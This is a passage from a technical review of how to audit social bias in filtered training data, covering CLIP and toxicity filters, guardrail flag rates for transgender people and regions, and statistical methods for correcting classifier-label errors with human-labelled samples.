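To study the pictures themselves, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face analysis service on 100,000 images and examined the roughly 11,000 with exactly one detected face. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so their share rose from 59% to 62%. Women over 20 were less likely to pass the filter than men of the same age, while boys and young men were less likely to pass than girls and young women. A constant error in the gender labels would affect the counts before and after filtering equally, but an error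 related to the CLIP score would distort the comparison.

A second method, which grouped faces by their similarity to reference portraits, also found a higher pass rate for men (28% versus 25%). By this method, pictures labelled Black had the highest pass rate of any racial group and those labelled Asian the lowest, so the filter did not simply favour white people. But the method used CLIP to compare the faces, so its labels may share errors with the filter.

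Hong and colleagues also calculated pass rates for combinations of gender and content, which an auditor needs to detect a change in an association. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often when they also mentioned men, while those containing "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women. This fits the idea that CLIP filtering favours stereotypes, but captions containing "Texas" or "comfortable" also passed more often when they mentioned men. The researchers selected the words with the largest differences, and the candidates included words found in as few as 100 captions. With 50 captions per gender, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points, so some of the words were probably selected by luck.

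Differences in pass rates also do not prove that CLIP responds to the group. Hong and colleagues note that some groups may appear more often on sites with good captions. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website, presumably because their captions are accurate. A group that appears often in stock photos would pass more often for that reason alone. English captions also passed more often, at 48% compared with 30% overall, because CLIP was trained on English.

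Filtering with CLIP may have strengthened the association between men and crime words in LAION-400M, but it is unlikely to have created most of it. LAION had filtered the dataset this way before Girrbach and colleagues audited it. For filtering alone to raise men's share of the people in crime-captioned images from about 55% to 86%, CLIP would have had to keep such images of men at about five times the rate for women. In CommonPool, the overall pass rate for men was only about 15% higher than for women. Settling the question would require the pairs that LAION discarded.

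Filters for sexual content can remove harmless photographs of women more often than those of men. If a developer applied LAION's classifier to equal numbers of harmless photographs of women and men, and it made errors at the rates Leu and colleagues measured on web photos, women's share of the remaining photographs would fall from 50% to 45%.

Some newer methods have a model select data for its own further training. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) acknowledges that such a model tends to keep examples that confirm what it has already learned, which could favour majority views. Its method mixes in other data to counter this. Removing non-English captions also has drawbacks that common tests can miss. *FineVision* (2025) cites 2024 research in which English-only filtering improved scores on Western-centred tests but made models worse at understanding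 other cultures.

### Filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 study by Stranisci, Hardmeier and others, compared four filters with three *guardrails*, models that check a deployed language model's inputs and outputs. C4's blocklist agreed fairly well with two guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (Cohen's kappa of about 0.50 for each). The third, Llama-Guard, agreed less well with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (0.34 and 0.30). The table shows how often each system flagged sentences about cisgender (not transgender) and transgender people.

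| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT, a classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

A word list again has the largest gap among the four filters. The researchers calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the table does not mean that C4's blocklist would remove three quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

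This selection can create a difference by itself. Suppose the blocklist flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag another 100 sentences about cisgender people but only 25 about transgender people. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 50% for cisgender people and 80% for transgender people, although it flags 1% of all sentences about each group. The selection could also hide a real difference if every filter flagged sentences about one group twice as often.

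The researchers did not use the guardrails to select sentences, but the guardrails' flag rates still depend on which sentences were selected. If the selected sentences about transgender people contain more sexual vocabulary, guardrails that tend to flag the same text as the blocklist will flag more of them. It is still plausible that these systems flag text about transgender people too often. To measure by how much, the researchers would have to divide the number of flagged sentences that mention the group by the total number of sentences that mention it.

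The same study's most extreme figures are for Central America. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the selected sentences that mentioned the region, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The researchers do not report how many sentences or documents these figures represent, and a region needed only 50 sentences to be included. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the Central America sentences, which implies that there were at least 400, because one flagged sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to 0.3% or more.

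Even 400 sentences could come from a few websites that repeat the same text. Rates this close to 100% would be surprising in varied writing about a whole region, but normal if the sentences were copies of one pornographic advert. The published confidence intervals for these rates are calculated as if every sentence were independent, so they would not reveal this repetition. Counting the distinct websites and removing near-identical sentences would show whether the result reflects writing about Central America more broadly.

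Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences from the study, and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The students agreed on 85% of sentences (kappa = 0.46).

The 88.5% does not estimate how much filtered text is harmless. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and people are likely to reject more of the flags on such sentences. The researchers also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which may have led the students to keep offensive text they considered informative. A random sample of flagged sentences would give a better estimate.

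### When the unfiltered data is unavailable

Auditors can rarely compare a dataset before and after filtering, because few developers release both versions. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and found that most developers had not released the scripts needed to repeat their filtering. They list ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, for which they found no mention of a strategy for filtering harmful content. The report on Google's Gemma models mentions rules and classifiers but does not identify them.

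A version published as "unfiltered" has usually been through earlier filtering. CommonPool's creators had already removed images and captions that classifiers flagged as sexual or toxic, and the version of C4 without the blocklist still went through all the other cleaning rules. Comparing two versions therefore shows only the effect of the step that differs between them. Dodge and colleagues host a version of C4's source data filtered only by language, but an association found there could still come from the language detector or from the way Common Crawl prioritizes heavily linked sites.

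## Checking and correcting classifier-based results

Auditors usually cannot get back what a filter removed, but they can check a classifier's labels on the data that remain. They have people label a small random sample of the dataset, compare those reference labels with the classifier's, and use the differences to correct the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the items into cells by group and classifier label, such as flagged documents about group A, unflagged documents about group A, and the same two cells for group B.
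2. Draw a random sample from each cell and note what fraction of the cell it makes up.
3. Have people label the sampled items without seeing the classifier's labels.
4. Estimate the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate separately for each group.
5. Correct each group's share and calculate a margin of error, allowing for the fact that the error rates are themselves estimates.

If a model inferred the group as well as the content, people have to label both for each sampled item. In the invented example of 100,000 images, some of them blurred, one model labelled 1,950 images as men in violent scenes. People who checked a random 200 of those would find that about half of the scenes were not violent. Correcting for this would remove most of the false difference between men and women, provided people can see more in a blurred image than the model can.

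### Why accuracy on a public benchmark is not enough

A classifier's false positive rate is an average over many kinds of harmless text, so it depends on the mix. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless crime reports and 0.5% of other harmless documents. On a benchmark where 5% of the harmless documents are crime reports, its false positive rate is about 1%. If crime reports make up 25% of the harmless documents about group B in the audited dataset, the rate for that group is about 2.9%. The 1% rate is correct for the benchmark, but using it to correct the count for group B would leave most of the false positives in the result.

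Developers tend to publish a single accuracy figure for all groups combined. If the classifier was trained on items from the benchmark used to test it, it will make fewer errors there than on new text.

### Sampling by the classifier's own labels

A simple random sample contains few examples of rare content. If 2% of the documents about group A are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 of them will include about 20 toxic ones. If the classifier flags 16 of those 20, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%.

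Auditors can find more toxic documents by drawing half their sample from those the classifier flagged, but they must reweight the results. Suppose 100,000 documents mention group A. The classifier flags 2,580, of which 1,600 are toxic, and leaves 97,420 unflagged, of which 400 are toxic. A random 500 flagged documents will include about 310 toxic ones, and a random 500 unflagged documents about 2. Without weights, these counts give a sensitivity of 99% (310 of 312) and a false positive rate of 28% (190 of 688), while the true figures are 80% and 1%.

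The unweighted figures are wrong because flagged documents make up half the sample but less than 3% of the dataset. Each flagged document in the sample represents about 5 documents in the dataset, and each unflagged one represents about 195. With these weights, the classifier caught an estimated 1,600 toxic documents and missed 390, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. The weighted false positive rate is 1.0%.

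The estimate of missed documents still depends on only two sampled items. If the 500 unflagged documents in the sample had happened to include five toxic ones, the estimated sensitivity would have been 62%, and with none it would have been 100%. Auditors who need to know what a classifier misses should therefore take more than half of the sample from unflagged documents.

### The correction formula

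The flagged share *q* equals sensitivity × *p* plus the false positive rate × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true share. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides leaves

$$q-\text{false positive rate}=(\text{sensitivity}-\text{false positive rate})\times p$$

and dividing by the bracket gives the true share:

$$p=\frac{q-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

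Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the invented example with unequal errors, 2% of the documents about each group were toxic and the sensitivity was 80% for both. The false positive rate was 1% for group A and 3% for group B. The table shows the results of correcting the flagged shares with each group's own false positive rate and with a pooled rate of 2%.

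| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged share, uncorrected** | 2.58% | 4.54% | 1.76 |
| **Corrected with each group's own rate** | (2.58 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 2.00% | (4.54 − 3) / (80 − 3) = 2.00% | 1.0 |
| **Corrected with the pooled rate** | (2.58 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 0.74% | (4.54 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 3.26% | 4.4 |

The pooled correction is worse than no correction. It subtracts too much from group A and too little from group B, then divides both results by 0.78, which widens the false gap. An auditor who used it could report having corrected for classifier error, yet would be more than twice as far off as one who had ignored the error.

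Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. The two groups were answers to biology questions from two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and a third model judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded the true gap. Using separate error rates for each model gave a gap near zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. This is an extreme case because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

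Pooling also failed on mathematics questions. The two models were practically tied, but the shared correction produced a false gap of 8.9 points, even though the judge's performance on the two models did not differ detectably. An auditor therefore cannot justify pooling just by finding no detectable difference in error rates, particularly with a small sample.

The formula can also give impossible answers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the corrected share is negative whenever the flagged share is below the false positive rate. If the auditor had overestimated group A's false positive rate at 3%, the corrected share would be −0.5%. Rounding this up to zero would hide that at least one input is wrong.

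When a classifier flags nothing, the correction formula returns zero or less whatever the true share is, and only independent human labels can give an estimate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), for example, a language model that checked the work of AI agents reported no defects in one test.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The corrected share depends on error rates estimated from a small sample, so its margin of error has to include the uncertainty in those rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a *bootstrap*, which repeats a calculation many times on randomly redrawn data. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to label whether items in different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with reference labels, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers redrew the papers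 and the two error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction formula each time, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

Three errors in 94 give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could easily be 1% or 6%. If the model had called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.1% with the estimated rate, 4.6% with a rate of 1%, and negative with a rate of 6%.

Redrawing whole papers matters because items about the same paper resemble each other. An auditor of web data should likewise redraw whole websites, because one site may repeat the same text on many pages.

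### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the classifier's total without estimating sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts from the classifier's average over the whole dataset and subtracts its average error on the items that people have labelled, called the *rectifier*. In the invented case, the classifier flags 4.54% of documents about group B. In a random sample of 1,000 of these documents, the classifier flags about 45 and people label 20 of the 1,000 as toxic. The classifier therefore overcounts by about 2.5 percentage points, and subtracting this from 4.54% gives a corrected rate of 2.0%.

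A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{human share in sample}+\lambda\,(\text{flagged share in dataset}-\text{flagged share in sample})$$

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ is 1. The method sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor classifier gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction formula. Their variance formulas give the approximate 95% margins in the table, in percentage points, for the invented case if people label 1,000 random documents per group and the classifier labels far more.

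| Method | Group A (true share 2%) | Group B (true share 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 | ±0.9 |
| Correction formula | ±0.9 | ±1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.7 | ±1.1 |
| PPI++ | ±0.6 | ±0.7 |

For group B, the correction formula is less precise than using the 1,000 human labels alone. Most of the documents about that group that the classifier flags are harmless, so its labels add more noise than information unless the method gives them less weight. Even PPI++ leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point in the difference between the groups, half the size of the shares themselves. Halving this uncertainty would take about four times as many human labels.

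Prediction-powered inference remains valid however inaccurate the classifier is, but it assumes that the labelled items represent the whole dataset and that the classifier did not train on them. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, using house prices predicted from satellite images. Reusing the training data made the confidence intervals too narrow. When the chance that a house had a recorded price depended on the price itself, every method gave biased results, including using the recorded prices alone. An image audit could be biased in the same way if annotators skip pictures they find unclear or upsetting, because the labelled sample would contain too few of them.

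### Design-based supervised learning

*Design-based supervised learning*, or DSL, is a related method for samples in which some items had a higher chance of selection than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, first train a model to predict the human label from the classifier's label and other facts about the document. They then replace every document's label with a corrected one:

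$$\text{corrected label}=\text{prediction}+\frac{\text{human label}-\text{prediction}}{\text{probability of selection}}$$

The second term applies only to documents that people labelled. Suppose the prediction for an unflagged document is 0.1, the auditor had a 1 in 200 chance of selecting it, and people call it toxic (1). Its corrected label is 0.1 + 0.9 × 200 = 180.1. That value makes no sense for one document, but it also represents similar documents that nobody read, so the average over the dataset is still correct. The method predicts each document's label with a model that was not trained on that document, so that the predictions don't look more accurate than they are.

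DSL needs no assumption about the classifier's errors, but the auditor must know each document's probability of being selected for checking, and every probability must be above zero. An auditor who checks only flagged documents therefore cannot use it. The original version of DSL corrects only inferred content, so it does not help when a model inferred the group.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels from a classifier with 90% accuracy gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Across 18 real datasets, DSL's intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. But DSL sometimes improved only slightly on using human labels alone. On a toxicity task where a language model was 57% accurate, the typical error in the estimated share was 34.9 percentage points without correction, 5.0 with 100 human labels alone and 4.9 with DSL.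 On a misinformation task with 78% accuracy, the errors were 9.2, 5.0 and 4.3 points.

### Maximum likelihood adjustment

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose *maximum likelihood adjustment*, which can handle an inferred group as well as inferred content. It fits a model of the association the auditor wants to measure together with a model of how the classifier's label depends on the true label and other variables. If the group is inferred, it adds a third model of how common each group is.

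If people have labelled an item, the method uses their label. Otherwise, it weights each possible true label by its probability. In the invented case, a flagged document about group B would count as roughly 35% toxic and 65% harmless, because 1.6 of every 4.54 flagged documents are toxic.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared four correction methods in four simulated situations, using classifiers that were only 72–74% accurate and between 100 and 400 human labels. The classifier errors affected either the explanatory variable or the outcome, and were either random or related to another variable. Only maximum likelihood adjustment produced estimates centred on the true value in all four situations. Another method, which needs only a classifier's published error rates, failed when the errors depended on other variables, for much the same reason that the pooled correction fails.

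The method's weakness is that the auditor has to specify what the errors depend on. If a gender classifier makes more mistakes in dark images and the auditor leaves brightness out of the model, the correction may be incomplete. The confidence intervals were also unreliable when a classifier inferred the outcome and there were few human labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend analysing human labels first and adding a classifier only if those labels are not enough to answer the question.

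### How much correction helped with language models

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and language-model labels on their social science tasks. When people labelled some texts and a model labelled the rest, without correction, the analysis found a difference in 30–38% of the cases where there was none. With 100 human labels alone, this rate was about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a method similar to DSL that concentrates human labelling on texts the model probably got wrong, reduced it to the 5% expected by chance.

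But the correction increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected combination. Overall, 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases, compared with 31% for the best models' labels alone and 50% for the smallest models' labels alone.

This comparison probably overstates how well a sample of human labels works, because the sample could be as much as 70% of the full set of human labels used as the reference. In a web dataset, 1,000 documents would be a tiny fraction of the total and would miss many of the small differences that a complete count would reveal. The result still gives auditors a good reason to spend money on annotators before spending it on a larger model.

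### A test for face datasets

For pictures of faces, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, leave the measured shares as they are and instead make the statistical test more cautious. Three people labelled the gender and skin type of 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 celebrity photographs, so the researchers could compare the test's results with those from fully labelled data.

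Lafargue and colleagues test whether a dataset matches an expected distribution, such as an even split of men and women or the age distribution of the world's population. Before running the test, they replace a fraction of the classifier's labels, equal to its error rate, with random draws from the expected distribution. They repeat this many times and take the median result. In a second test, they compare ages and skin types between men and women after randomly swapping some of the inferred gender labels and replacing some of the inferred ages or skin types with human labels.

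The adjustment made both tests less likely to find a difference. Of 135 tests against an expected distribution, the dataset passed 20 with the adjustment and 6 without it. The adjustment changed 88 of 126 comparisons between men and women, and 84 of those changes were towards finding no difference. Even with the adjustment, 11 of 70 comparisons on the generated faces found a difference that the fully labelled data did not show.

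Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between men and women tends to accept "no difference" too readily. They prefer this because frequent false alarms might discourage companies from using the tool. An auditor looking for harm might reasonably prefer more false alarms to missed differences.

Random replacement also does little to correct errors that favour one group. In the invented example of crime-related captions, men were 50% of the people in the images, but the classifier labelled 57.5% of the people as men, and 87.5% of its labels were correct. Replacing 12.5% of the labels with coin tosses lowers the measured share only to 56.6%. The correction formula, with error rates measured in those images, gives (57.5 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 50%.

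### Safeguards that do not need human labels

Human labels are expensive, so auditors often rely on cheaper checks, and a popular one is whether several models agree. But models make many of the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong label. Wang and Song found that four models all mislabelled the same 170 film reviews. Egami and colleagues treat an average of several models' labels as another imperfect label that needs correcting.

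Changing the threshold can make a false result look reliable. Suppose the auditor in the invented case raises it, so that sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% and the false positive rates fall to 0.2% for group A and 0.8% for group B. The classifier now flags 1.2% of the documents about A and 1.8% of those about B, a ratio of 1.49, although the true shares are still equal. The false association remains at this much stricter threshold because the classifier gives harmless documents about B higher scores than harmless documents about A, and raising the threshold does not change the scores.

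Replacing the classifier is more informative when the result changes than when it stays the same. Baumann and colleagues found that for 98% of real differences, at least one combination of model and prompt missed the difference, and for 68% at least one reversed it. Even among the seven best models, at least one combination found a difference in 70% of cases where none existed. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample reduced the rate of wrong conclusions by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

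If an association appears in one classifier's labels but not in another's, at least one classifier is wrong, and the auditor should report both results. An association that appears in both may still result from an error the classifiers share.

A direct count is a better check, because a word list usually fails for different reasons than a classifier does. If slurs are also more common near the name of group B, the toxicity result becomes more credible. But the two methods can share a source, as HateSonar's training data and the Hatebase word list do. A document can also be toxic without containing a slur. When the count and the classifier disagree, someone has to read a sample of the documents to see which is more accurate.

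### Correction towards the annotators

All the correction methods depend on the reference labels being correct. Suppose that 2% of the documents about each group are toxic, but the annotators wrongly label 1% of the harmless documents about group B as toxic because they misread its dialect. Even a perfect correction will then give a rate of 2.98% for B and 2% for A, a ratio of about 1.5 when the true ratio is 1. More labels from the same annotators will narrow the margin of error but won't remove this bias.

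Tests of correction methods rarely reveal this because they score each method against human labels. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the remaining labels are more reliable than those an auditor would get for ordinary web pages. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that a model could in principle allow for human error too, but it would need further assumptions because nobody observes the true label.

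To find out how much the corrected result depends on the annotators, auditors can keep each person's labels instead of only the majority vote, recruit some annotators who speak the dialect being studied, and calculate the result separately for different groups of annotators. Two people who checked the perceived-race labels for LAION-400M agreed only moderately, so for perceived race the range of results across annotators may be more useful than any single corrected figure.

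### What to record

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend publishing uncorrected results beside corrected ones, and Fiedler recommends stating whether the compared groups share error rates. Baumann and colleagues add that researchers should choose models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they tried. Together with the needs of a dataset audit, this suggests the following record:

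| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Analysis object | Whether the group and the content each come from the data directly or from an inferred signal |
| Model | Name, exact version and date of use, and the full prompt for a language model |
| Threshold | The score at which a label counts, and the reason for choosing it |
| Term lists | Every word, the matching rule, and any terms removed |
| Reference labels | Number of items in each cell, probability of selection, instructions, and who the annotators were |
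| Errors per group | Sensitivity and false positive rate with the counts behind them, and whether groups share any rates |
| Share left unlabelled | Items marked "unclear" or dropped, separately for items with and without the content |
| Results | Uncorrected and corrected figures, the method, and which sources of uncertainty the margin covers |
| Alternatives tried | Every model, prompt and threshold, including those that found no association |

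Auditors can easily overlook the people a classifier leaves unlabelled, though they can affect the results more than all the errors in the labels. If a classifier marks half the people in a dataset "unclear" and puts 10% of the rest in some group, that group's true share of the dataset could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, even if every assigned label is correct. Labelling a random sample of the "unclear" cases by hand would narrow that range.
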